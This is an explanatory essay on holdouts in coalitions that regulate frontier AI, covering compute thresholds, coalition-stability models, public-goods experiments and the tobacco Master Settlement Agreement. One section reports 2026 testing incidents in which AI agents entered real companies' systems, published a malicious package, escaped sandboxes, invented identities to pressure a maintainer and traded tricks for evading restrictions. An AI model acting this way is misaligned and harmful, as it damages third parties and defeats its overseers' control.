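# Managing holdouts in coalitions that coordinate rules for frontier AI

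## What is a holdout, and why does one matter to rules for frontier AI?

California requires high-revenue companies that train very large AI models to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe. Most US states and most countries have no such rule, and a company could train, run or sell its next model from one of those places instead.

A holdout is a party that refuses to join or accept a deal, either to stay free of it or to win better terms. A coalition here is a group of jurisdictions that agree to apply common or matching rules. A jurisdiction is a body with power to make and enforce law in a territory, such as California, a country or the European Union. Holdouts complicated cigarette settlements, government debt talks and environmental treaties long before large AI models existed. They became a practical issue for AI when some governments began to regulate it and others did not.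 California and New York enacted laws on the most capable models in 2025, and the EU's regulators gained the power to fine developers in August 2026, while other governments took no similar steps or opposed them.

### Four reasons for not paying for a roof

Twelve owners share a building with a leaking roof. A new roof costs $60,000, or $5,000 each. One owner declines to pay because he expects the others to go ahead anyway, which would keep his flat dry too. He is a free rider: he benefits from what others give up without giving up anything himself. A second owner wants the roof and would pay her share, but the builder will not start without all twelve signatures, and she withholds hers until the others agree to mend her balcony as well. A third signs at once and is thanked for it, but never sends the money. In a coalition he would be a non-enforcing member, a party that has joined but does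 not carry out the rules. A fourth has read the surveyor's report and thinks the new roof is too heavy for the walls, so he would refuse it even if it were free.

These labels overlap, because "holdout" describes a party's position and "free rider" describes what it gains. The man who will not pay is both. The man who signed but sent nothing is a free rider inside the agreement. The top-floor owner is a holdout on principle, but he will also become a free rider, without meaning to, if the roof goes up and the walls hold.

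The best way to deal with a holdout depends on the motive. A penalty larger than $5,000 should persuade the free rider to join. Repairing the bargainer's balcony will get his signature, though it may also encourage the other eleven owners to make similar demands. Neither measure works on the owner who signed but did not pay, and only checking the accounts will expose him. Fining the objector does not settle the dispute about the walls, and he may be right. Motives are also hard to observe from outside, since a free rider has an incentive to talk like an objector.

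Governments hold out in much the same ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, says countries are tempted to free-ride because they gain when others restrict dangerous capabilities but prefer to keep their own lead. It also describes the non-enforcing member, a state that signs a safety agreement and secretly carries on through classified programmes or private companies. A government with many advanced chips or a leading developer is well placed to hold out for concessions. Other governments object openly. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that the US federal government has actively opposed state rules for frontier AI out of concern about overregulation. A smaller country may doubt that acting alone is worthwhile. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British policy, warns that strict and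 broad rules in the UK alone might deny its citizens the technology's benefits without much reducing the global risk, though it favours well-designed rules over none.

### What frontier AI is, and why the law counts operations

Frontier AI models are those that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, according to a common definition used in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). The models that qualify therefore change as the technology improves.

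According to CSIS, only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and money to build a frontier model, and much the same companies (Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI) advise lawmakers everywhere. All four have American owners or headquarters. China is the other main producer, with developers including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

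Laws usually identify frontier models by compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, which depends on advanced chips such as Nvidia's. The legal measure is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers". Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes these as frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure, poses systemic risk, and it sets no revenue test.

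Such a line is attractive because it exempts nearly everyone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for national and international institutions, observes that only a few companies can carry out a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year. A regulator can also apply the line before release, when nobody yet knows what the model can do. The revenue test then spares small developers the costliest paperwork. The choice of number greatly affects how many models are covered. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that in May 2026 three models on Epoch's list were above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen more were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On those estimates, the European line caught about eighteen models and the Californian line three.

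The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough proxy for its danger. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in October that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a way round the threshold that needs no extra training. A developer can let a finished model sample many answers or reason for longer, so a capability that might otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations may take only 10²⁴. Ansari would keep the threshold as a first screen but argues that it cannot be the whole regime. Some developers may therefore fall outside a coalition's rule because their models never reached the threshold, not because they refused it. The EU's AI Office can designate a model below its threshold, and California's technology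 department must report each year from 2027 on whether the law's definitions need changing.

### How an outsider undoes a coalition's rule

Activity can **relocate** to where the rule does not apply. The best-documented case so far involves a restriction on chip exports rather than a safety rule, but companies could avoid a safety rule in the same way. The United States keeps Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China, so Chinese companies have leased time in data centres in Singapore and Malaysia that non-Chinese firms own and run. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that this arrangement complied with US controls at the time. Asia Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers there, apparently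 without breaking any law. The Biden administration had designed a "diffusion rule" to close this loophole, but Washington scrapped it, according to The Irish Times. A rule-maker that controls something the work needs, as the United States does with these chips, can try to restrict the work abroad as long as it remains willing to do so.

It can also attach its rule to the place of sale. A developer that wants European customers gains little by training elsewhere if the duty arises when the model reaches the European market. But such a rule may not cover a model that the company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) examines duties that begin on "deployment" or when a company places a system on the market, and finds that the European and American rules it examines are unclear or uneven on whether they cover internal use. A developer might then train abroad,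 sell nothing at home and still use a powerful model internally.

A holdout can weaken a rule through competitive pressure even if no company moves there. Firms inside the coalition bear a cost that rivals outside do not, and they will complain to their governments about it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) borrows an earlier definition to describe the underlying trap among AI companies, in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that it gains by defecting. The temptation to defect grows when a rule binds one company but not its competitor.

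The strength of the pressure depends on the rule. Publishing a safety framework takes a large developer some staff time, while a rule that delayed each release by two months would use up more than a quarter of a seven-month lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports and rebuts OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage", the movement of business to places with lax rules, will shift AI development to jurisdictions with little oversight, and that even modest compliance requirements could harm national security by slowing progress. China, usually the rival people have in mind, has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023, including security assessments and content reviews before release. Some analysts there fear that these rules slow Chinese firms more than Western ones. This suggests that China is more constrained than the warning implies, but not that its rules are like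 those elsewhere, since content reviews don't test for catastrophic risks. A legislature may also give in to a fear of rivals that is only half justified.

Even if a coalition's own developers stay within its borders and follow its rules, a developer elsewhere can still cause it harm. This happened on a small scale in 2026, when several developers disclosed that AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks without a person guiding each step, had broken into real systems during tests of their hacking skill.

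Google's case is the simplest. In May, its Gemini model was working on an exercise to retrieve information from a fictional company. The company shared its name with a real one, and the test environment had an internet connection that it should not have had. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model entered three companies' systems and stopped once it identified the companies as real. It entered one system by guessing passwords and the other two with credentials it found in a public repository.

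Anthropic found four such incidents among its own models, all in exercises from a single outside partner. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Anthropic first called the incidents closer to operational failures, but revised that view after finding that the model had ignored strong evidence that its surroundings were real. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that in July OpenAI said models under test had escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them. OpenAI said the models had then compromised part of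 the production infrastructure at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code.

Two more incidents show the border more clearly. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with internet access deliberately left open and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. One agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. In the second incident, OpenAI's agents spent part of the spring and summer on a German-language wiki for programmers, trading answers to test questions and tricks for evading their restrictions. AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents'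 takeover of German site* (2026) puts the number of messages they left at about 18,000. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a September 4 Reuters report by Seetharaman and Satter, cites two people who said OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet.

These incidents show that a mistake in one country's laboratory can reach a server or a person in another within hours, and that the second country learns of it late. Holdouts were not to blame. The developers were American companies, at least some of them subject to California's law, and one of the testers was a government institute whose whole purpose is safety. Bad test design caused much of the trouble. The European Commission did receive a report on the wiki because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains, the AI Act obliges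 providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission would not say when the report arrived. It would have had much less power over a developer with no European business.

### Countries, states and companies

A holdout can be a country, a US state or a company, and their legal positions differ greatly. A country has no legislature above it, so a coalition of other countries must persuade it, pay it or penalise it for refusing. A US state can also refuse to join its neighbours, but it shares a market and a constitution with them, and Congress can override its AI law through preemption. A company can decline a voluntary deal but is still subject to the law wherever it does business. For example, a developer may refuse to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but it must still meet its duties under the AI Act.

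In September 2026, 26 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states or territories, cited the testing incidents in asking Congress to regulate AI and leave state laws standing. *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) lists signatories from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa. The attorneys general of the other 26 states did not sign. Some may object to the request, others may dislike a single clause, and a few may not have responded, so absence alone does not make any of them a holdout.

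Rules for frontier AI are too new to show which of these parties give way, and to what, but older bargains have a longer record. In 1998, 46 US states and the main cigarette makers signed the Master Settlement Agreement, while other cigarette makers stayed out and were free to undersell those who had signed. When governments that could not pay their bonds asked creditors to accept less, some creditors held out for the full sum. State attorneys general who sue a company together have had to decide what to do about colleagues who will not join or will not settle. In each case, people designed remedies, others tried to get around them, and we can examine the results. The comparison with AI is limited, because those bargains had courts behind them and the stakes were mostly money, which could be repaid late. A coalition of countries has no such court to rely on, and money may not repair the harm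 a frontier model does.

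## Why do voluntary coalitions stay small, and what makes them grow?

No court can force countries to stay in a coalition, so it lasts only as long as each member prefers being in to being out. Economists' standard model of that choice began with work on price-fixing. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) studied an industry in which some firms form a cartel and set the price, while the rest sell as much as they like at that price. The cartel keeps the price high by producing less. Outsiders benefit from the high price without cutting their own output, so an outsider always earns more than a member. George Stigler described the same problem with mergers in 1950, writing that a merger's promoter could expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

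d'Aspremont and colleagues apply two tests to a cartel. It is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. A stable coalition passes both. They proved that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has at least one stable cartel, because a firm that leaves pushes the price down and may lose more from the fall than it gains from its freedom. The stable cartel can be very small, though. In their worked example it has three members, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred.

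Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, applied the same reasoning to pollution, with countries in place of firms. They found that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that treaties without an outside enforcer can achieve little when many countries share the resource.

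### Ten jurisdictions, three members

Suppose ten jurisdictions could each restrain their frontier developers, for instance by holding back models that fail a safety test. Restraint sets a jurisdiction back by 10 arbitrary units in lost business and slower progress. It also makes everyone a little safer, which is worth 4 units to each of the ten, including the one that showed restraint.

Suppose each of ten jurisdictions would give up 10 by exercising restraint, and its restraint would benefit every jurisdiction, including itself, by 4. A jurisdiction acting alone would lose 6, so it does nothing. Two acting together would each get 8, still less than the 10 they give up. With three, each gets 12 and nets 2, so three is the smallest group that gains from restraint. The other seven also get 12 each and give up nothing.

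None of the three members wants to leave, because the other two would then give up and the leaver would get nothing. None of the seven outsiders wants to join, because a fourth member would net only 6 (four times 4, less 10) instead of the 12 it already gets. Three is therefore the stable size. If a larger coalition formed, any member could gain 6 by leaving, since it would avoid the 10 and lose only the 4 that its own restraint had brought it.

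| Members | Each member nets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 90 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 120 |
| 6 | 14 | 24 | 180 |
| 9 | 26 | 36 | 270 |
| 10 | 30 | no outsiders | 300 |

All ten jurisdictions would be better off if they all joined, at 30 each, than if only three did. But each would most like the other nine to restrain themselves while it does not. Even the small coalition may be slow to form, since every jurisdiction would rather be one of the seven outside it than one of its three members.

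With a hundred jurisdictions and the same costs and benefits, the stable coalition would still have three members, but it would capture about 3% of the possible gain instead of 30%. This illustrates Barrett's conclusion about large numbers. Coalitions can be bigger when there is less to gain. With ten jurisdictions, if each act of restraint were worth 1.5 to each jurisdiction instead of 4, it would take seven members to cover the cost, and that coalition would be stable. But each member would net only 0.5, and even full membership would bring each only 5.

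Allowing for differences between countries does not help much. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of this research and reports that stable coalitions usually have two or three members without extra incentives. It cites work by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which larger coalitions of unequal countries do form, but only by including countries that contribute little to the common good. The same could easily happen with an AI agreement, because a government with no frontier developer gives up almost nothing by signing. An agreement with many signatories may therefore restrain very few models.

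### Paying outsiders and penalising them

The three members could pay others to join. A fourth jurisdiction loses 6 by joining, but its restraint is worth 4 to each of the three, or 12 in all, so they could pay it 6 and still gain. If they did this for all seven outsiders, each of the three would pay out 14 and finish with 16, up from 2. But each of the seven would finish with 36, so a paying member would do better to leave and wait for an offer. Carraro and Siniscalco found that payments financed by the members can enlarge a coalition, even to include every country, but only with some form of commitment.

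Leaving a coalition of four or more always gains a member 6, so a penalty of 6 on outsiders removes that gain, and a higher penalty makes joining the better choice. With the higher penalty, the coalition would grow from three members to all ten, one at a time. Nobody would then face the penalty, and each member would net 30.

That assumes three members can impose a penalty of more than 6. Suppose instead that the penalty is exclusion from members' markets, and that access to each market is worth 1 to an outsider. Three members can then impose a penalty of only 3, so nobody joins, but seven members can exceed the threshold of 6 and get the last three outsiders to join. Coalitions of three and ten are now both stable, and the jurisdictions could get stuck at three.

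*The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022) reaches a similar result for trade and global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it paid for them. If governments decide separately whether to make trade conditional on contributing, they face at best a coordination game, in which each government's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. The good outcome is possible but unreliable. The paper also examines an alternative in which governments decide together, through an agreement that commits them all.

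The economist William Nordhaus simulated such a penalty in 2015, using a "climate club" whose members adopt a target carbon price and charge a tariff on imports from non-members. He tried target prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne of carbon dioxide and tariffs of up to 10%. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2018) reports that his results range from full cooperation to none, with partial cooperation in between, depending on the tariff and the damage carbon does. The example of the ten jurisdictions suggests one reason for this range. If restraint cost each of them 30 instead of 10, the penalty would have to reach 26, so a tariff high enough to support a mild rule may be too low to support a strict one.

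A simulation also assumes that members will impose the tariff, whereas a real government would have to overrule its own importers and risk retaliation from the target. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, agrees that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommends addressing climate change through separate but linked agreements on individual gases. Some treaties have nonetheless used trade bans, so these obstacles can sometimes be overcome.

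An objector that expects no benefit from restraint would lose 10 by joining. With a penalty of 6, it would still stay out and would lose 6, while a penalty of 11 would make it join and lose 10. If it has judged its own interests correctly, the other members have forced it to accept a loss for their safety.

A non-enforcing member escapes the outsider penalty, and in a coalition of ten it gets 36 instead of 30. If the others would catch it half the time, the punishment has to be at least 12 to offset that gain of 6. If they sometimes punish honest members by mistake, honest jurisdictions have less reason to join. Making members pay for enforcement may also reduce contributions. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, describe an experiment by McEvoy and colleagues in which coalition members could break their commitments and could fund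 a third party to enforce them. Contrary to the theory, average contributions fell when members funded the enforcement.

### Refusing to start without everyone

A coalition can also set a minimum participation condition, so that its agreement takes effect only once enough parties have accepted. Negotiators of debt deals use such conditions too. This makes each signature decisive. If the deal requires all ten jurisdictions, one that refuses gets nothing, because no jurisdiction then exercises restraint, while one that signs gets 30 if the others sign too.

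This works only if the other nine would abandon the deal. They would still net 26 each by going ahead without the tenth, which would get 36, so a jurisdiction that expects them to go ahead will refuse to sign. Lower thresholds are more credible but achieve less. With a threshold of seven, six willing members must give up 14 each if the seventh stays away, while with a threshold of four, three members must give up only 2 each. A threshold of three is fully credible, since two members would lose by going ahead, but a coalition of three is stable without the clause.

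Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested whether people would turn down a worthwhile deal because somebody else was getting a free ride. They studied 164 people at the University of Amsterdam, in groups of four that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round every player received 20 points and decided how many to put into a common fund. Each point in the fund paid every player 0.4 points in one version and 0.65 in another. In the main groups, with 88 participants, players could first volunteer for an organisation that bound its members to contribute everything. It formed only if all the volunteers then approved it, and its members split a fee of 2 points. Players who had not volunteered could contribute nothing and still receive payments from the fund. The other 76 participants played without this option.

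With the lower return, three volunteers are enough to gain from forming the organisation. Each would get about 23.3 points, against 20 if nobody contributed, while the outsider would get 44. Players who cared only about their own points would have gone ahead, but groups with three volunteers did so in just 23% of 65 cases. When all four players volunteered, the organisation went ahead 69% of the time, and 94% of the time in the last five rounds. With the higher return, two volunteers should have been enough, but groups with two or three approved the organisation in fewer than four cases out of ten, compared with nine out of ten for groups with four.

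The option of forming an organisation raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points at the lower return. At the higher return, contributions rose from 12.4 to 14.1, an increase that could have been chance. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to fairness, because people disliked binding themselves while somebody else stayed unbound. If governments feel the same way, the nine jurisdictions might give up 26 each, and a condition requiring all ten would be more believable than the standard model implies.

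However, players lost little by refusing. Groups that failed to form an organisation at the lower return still contributed an average of 4.2 points per player, which left each player with about 22.5 points, compared with 23.3. The same four people also met again in the next round, so refusing may have been a way to press the fourth player to join. Similarly, after the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he did not think it would succeed without the Americans. But enough other countries ratified the treaty for it to take effect in 2005.

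Dannenberg and colleagues ran a larger experiment that comes closer to the ten jurisdictions. They recruited 500 students in Magdeburg, 100 for each of five versions, and put them in groups of ten for ten paid rounds. Under the payoffs they used, the stable coalition in theory again has three members. In one version, players who joined the coalition had to contribute the amount that was best for its members jointly, and an average of 3.50 players joined. The average contribution across all ten players was 12.1, no higher than the 12.3 in groups without a coalition. The group would have done best if each player had contributed 50.

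Coalitions grew when members had a say in the terms, but not when less was asked of them. In theory, halving the demand should have doubled the coalition to six members, but membership slipped to 3.22 and contributions fell to 8.5. In another version, each member proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal became binding on all members. Membership rose to 5.07 and contributions to 14.8, although the bigger coalitions tended to set less demanding minimums relative to what would have been best for them.

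Contributions were highest, at 22.1, when the experimenters placed all ten players under the lowest-proposal rule without asking them. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm conclude in the published version of the research, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014), that voluntary coalitions do less for cooperation than compulsory participation does. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compared unanimity with simple and qualified majorities, and found that the voting rule affected how much coalitions did and how widely they spread but made no significant difference to overall welfare.

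These results are some evidence against the common hope that a weak AI agreement now will gather members for a stronger one later. They give more support to letting reluctant governments help write the rule. But the players earned an average of only about €24 in Amsterdam and €11 in Magdeburg, and a government deciding whether to give up protection from a disaster has far more to lose by refusing on principle. Every player in a group had the same costs and benefits and knew what they were, while governments disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is. Software carried out the players' commitments, while a government may have to get a treaty through a legislature and worry that the next election will undo it. The experiments are therefore better evidence about motives, such as the dislike of being exploited, than about how many countries would join an agreement.

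### Members who look ahead

The standard model also assumes that members are short-sighted. A member of a coalition of six nets 14, and leaves because it would get 20 if the other five stayed. But the others would also have reason to leave, and the coalition would shrink to three, leaving the first deserter with 12. A member that foresees this will stay. By this reasoning, if members leave one at a time and never return, coalitions of three, six and nine are all stable. A coalition of ten is not, because a member that leaves can count on the other nine to stay.

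Foresight can thus make a large coalition possible without a penalty, but it does not determine which of the three sizes will result. Grabisch and colleagues trace the idea of foresight to a 2006 paper by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis. A country with foresight assumes neither that the other members will carry on as before if it leaves nor that the whole agreement will collapse.

Grabisch and colleagues then ask what happens if leaving has a cost, in money or reputation. In their numerical example, three countries suffer from pollution and a fourth does not, and countries join or leave one at a time. When leaving is free, the process always ends with a coalition of two of the three countries that suffer. When leaving costs at least 1.424, no country wants to leave any coalition, and an agreement among all four becomes stable. That figure is what the unharmed country would gain by leaving the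 full agreement, since it gets 4.5 outside and 3.076 inside before any sharing of the proceeds. For the ten jurisdictions, the equivalent exit cost is 6.

A penalty for leaving keeps members in a coalition but doesn't attract new ones. Once two of the harmed countries have formed a pair, the third does slightly better outside (2.557) than inside (2.414), and a penalty for leaving doesn't change that. On the paper's figures, short-sighted countries would still end up with a pair about 81% of the time. All four countries come together only if the unharmed country moves first. Grabisch and colleagues argue that countries with foresight should prefer that route, because after sharing the proceeds every country does at least as well as it would alone. But the unharmed country does only as well as it would alone, so it has little reason to act quickly. For frontier AI, the equivalent would be to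 start with a government that sees no danger. Damage to a country's reputation may also not be enough of a penalty to prevent exits, given that Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris climate agreement.

### When one project can ruin everything

In the example so far, each act of restraint helps a little, whatever the others do. Suppose instead that a single unrestrained project anywhere would cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint. Each jurisdiction still loses 10 by restraining itself, but now each gains 40 only if all ten comply. Full compliance still leaves each with a net gain of 30.

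In this all-or-nothing case, no jurisdiction gains by free riding. A jurisdiction that stays out while the others restrain themselves eliminates the benefit, so it gets 0 instead of 30. A condition requiring all ten signatures also becomes believable, because if nine jurisdictions went ahead without the tenth, each would lose 10.

But any jurisdiction can now block the deal by refusing to sign. Once nine have signed, the tenth can ask for money. Each of the nine stands to net 30, so together they would pay up to 270 for the last signature. The holdout would also lose 30 if the talks failed, so it may have to settle for less. If it took half of the total gain of 300 and the nine shared the other half, it would collect 120 from them on top of its own 30. In the earlier case, where each act of restraint helped a little, the tenth signature was worth only 36 to the other nine. A holdout that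 sincerely expects no benefit would need only 10 to cover its costs, but the nine would have to be able to tell it from one that is bargaining. Signing simultaneously would help, because otherwise every jurisdiction would want to sign last.

Trust is also a problem. A jurisdiction that restrains itself while another secretly does not spends 10 and gains nothing. It should go ahead only if it thinks the chance that all nine others will comply is above one in four. If the nine decide independently and are equally reliable, each has to be at least about 86% likely to comply.

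Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race between the US and China to build artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) would be a trust problem of this sort. Their opponents include Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. In 2024, a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Advocates of racing tend to see a race as inevitable and cooperation as naive.

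Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that states act rationally to survive, and argue that these assumptions make racing a very bad choice. A rival that expected to lose might attack before the project was finished. If the developers lost control of a system able to overwhelm any army, it could overwhelm their own country's too. Even if they kept control, a handful of people would have the means to overthrow their own government. Each state would therefore prefer mutual restraint to winning a race, and would race only if it expected the other to do so.

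Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a small table of payoffs. Both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, at least on the reading that fits their text. Read in the usual order, the printed table would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did, so there would be no dilemma. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in nine. This is why they say that verification can be far from perfect and still be enough. They add that the enormous data centres needed for such a project would be hard to hide, but concede that spreading the training over many sites could change this.

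The argument identifies a real possibility, but the low threshold depends on how bad it is to be the only state that held back. If that outcome is worth −20 instead of 0, a state needs to be 72% confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. The assumption of a decisive military advantage supports the lower value. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build. The argument therefore shows that restraint could hold once states trust each other, but does not show that they can establish that trust.

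Their claim is also limited to superintelligence. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because its military and civilian uses are almost impossible to tell apart and both will be widespread. Today's frontier rules are closer to an ordinary free-rider problem. If Californian developers test their agents more carefully, fewer accidents reach other places, even if developers there change nothing. A ban on superintelligence would be closer to the all-or-nothing case if one project really could ruin everyone. Someone who doubts that it could will see the development of superintelligence as ordinary competition and expect free riding.

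The right remedy depends on why cooperation fails. Inspections may be enough for two governments that would both hold back if they trusted each other, but they won't keep in a member that gains by leaving openly. The number of parties also matters. d'Aspremont and colleagues concluded that a cartel's stability depends on how much difference one member's departure makes. American and Chinese developers dominate the frontier, so either country's departure would matter a great deal, and each would know that the other was likely to follow. This concentration is a better starting point for a coalition than ten equal jurisdictions would be, as long as developers cannot move to a third country.

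## How did the tobacco settlement deal with companies and states that held out?

Like the members of a cartel, the cigarette companies that settled with the American states in 1998 had to worry about rivals that stayed out. Their settlement therefore offered those rivals good terms for joining and gave state governments a financial reason to pursue those that refused.

More than 40 states had sued tobacco companies, largely to recover what they had spent on treating smokers' illnesses. In November 1998, four major companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. The states gave up their claims in return for annual payments forever and limits on the companies' marketing, including an end to cartoons and outdoor advertising. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota did not join because they had already settled separately.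 Altria (2026), the parent of Philip Morris USA, puts the annual payments under the MSA and the four earlier deals at about $10.4 billion before adjustments.

Under the *Master Settlement Agreement*, the main annual payment rose from a base of $4.5 billion in 2000 to $9 billion in 2018, adjusted for inflation and sales volume. Each company's part depends on its share of the year's sales, so every extra pack it sells adds to its bill. Manufacturers that did not sign, known as non-participating manufacturers (NPMs), did not owe these payments and could keep advertising as before.

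### Good terms for 60 days

Small cigarette makers could join the settlement after its four founders. Those that joined within 60 days paid only on market share above their 1998 level or 125% of their 1997 level, whichever was higher. Any that joined later paid on every cigarette. An early joiner with 0.4% of the market in both years could grow to 0.5% without paying anything, and at 0.7% it would pay on 0.2 percentage points.

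The deadline gave small makers a reason not to wait for a better offer. A latecomer also had to make back payments as if it had joined in 1998. But the early joiners gained a lasting advantage over the founders, who had no exempt share.

More than fifty companies eventually joined, according to the NPM Adjustment Arbitration Panel's *Common Case Findings, State-Specific Findings for the State of Maryland* (2023), a decision by three retired judges. Some then failed to pay. General Tobacco was the largest NPM when it joined in July 2004, with twelve years to make its back payments. It fell short in 2006, and 42 states agreed not to bar its cigarettes while it tried to catch up. It kept missing back payments, and the states eventually took action against it. Another company, Bekenton, also joined and didn't pay. Iowa tried to make it put money aside as an NPM would have to, but a court refused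 because a company that had signed owed money only under the MSA. A company could therefore avoid the rules for NPMs by signing, and then pay nothing for a while.

### Cutting the states' payments

The founders also wanted protection against rivals that never joined. Their remedy, the NPM adjustment, lets them pay the states less if the signatories as a group lose market share. It works as follows:

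- Market share loss = (signatories' 1997 share − 2 points) − signatories' share in the year in question.
- Percentage cut in payments = 3 × market share loss, for a loss of up to 16⅔ points.

A Philip Morris witness put the original signatories' market share before the settlement at about 99.6%. If it fell to 92%, the drop would be 7.6 points, but the first two would not count. Payments would be cut by 3% for each of the remaining 5.6 points, or 16.8% in total. On payments of $8 billion, the companies would save about $1.34 billion.

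For losses above 16⅔ points, the cut starts at 50% and rises more slowly, by 50 ÷ (97.6 − 16⅔), or about 0.62 points, for each further point lost. If the signatories' share fell to 70%, the cut would be about 57%. The cut would reach 100% only if the signatories lost the whole market.

The multiple of three makes the reduction much more than compensation for lost sales, since the companies' payments already fall when they sell fewer cigarettes. Slides from the Kentucky Legislature call the reduction "punitive". Two conditions limit it slightly. A firm of economic consultants must find that the MSA's burdens were a significant factor in the loss of share, and the reduction does not apply if the makers that signed in the first two weeks ship more cigarettes than they did in 1997.

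The money comes from the states, although they do not make or sell cigarettes. Unlike the companies, however, the states can tax, license and sue the makers that stay out. A state that had already received its settlement money would otherwise have had little reason to spend money policing a few cheap brands for the benefit of Philip Morris.

### Making outsiders set money aside

A state can avoid the cut if it had a law that "effectively and fully neutralizes" the signatories' cost disadvantage and "diligently enforced" it throughout the year. The MSA includes a model escrow statute that the companies agreed in advance would qualify. The law firm Troutman notes that all the settling states passed nearly identical versions.

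The statute requires a cigarette maker either to join the MSA and pay, or to stay out and deposit money in a bank for each cigarette it sells in the state. The deposit began at about 19 cents per pack of 20 in 1999 and rose to about 38 cents in 2007, before adjustment for inflation. The maker receives the interest as it is earned and gets the deposit back after 25 years, unless the state first wins or settles a claim against the maker. A maker that knowingly fails to deposit can face a penalty of up to three times the missing amount, and after a second knowing violation a court can ban its sales for up to two years.

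The official reason for the deposits is that an NPM, which has not settled with any state, might make quick profits and close down, leaving nothing for a state that later sued it over smokers' medical bills. The deposits also raise the NPM's costs, although by less than an outright payment would. A maker that borrows at 10% and earns 4% on its deposit loses about 55 cents in today's money for each dollar it locks away for 25 years. The actual loss depends on interest rates and how easily the maker can borrow, and small firms usually pay higher rates.

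### Passing the cut to states that fail

When a state proves that it enforced its statute, its part of the cut does not disappear. The other states have to bear it, in proportion to their shares of the settlement money, up to the whole of their payment for the year. With a cut of 16.8% and total payments of $8 billion, the results depend heavily on how many states fail:

| Failing states' share of all payments | Cut to each failing state's payment | Total saved by the companies |
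|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.8% | $1.34 billion |
| 50% | 33.6% | $1.34 billion |
| 25% | 67.2% | $1.34 billion |
| 10% | 100% | $0.80 billion |

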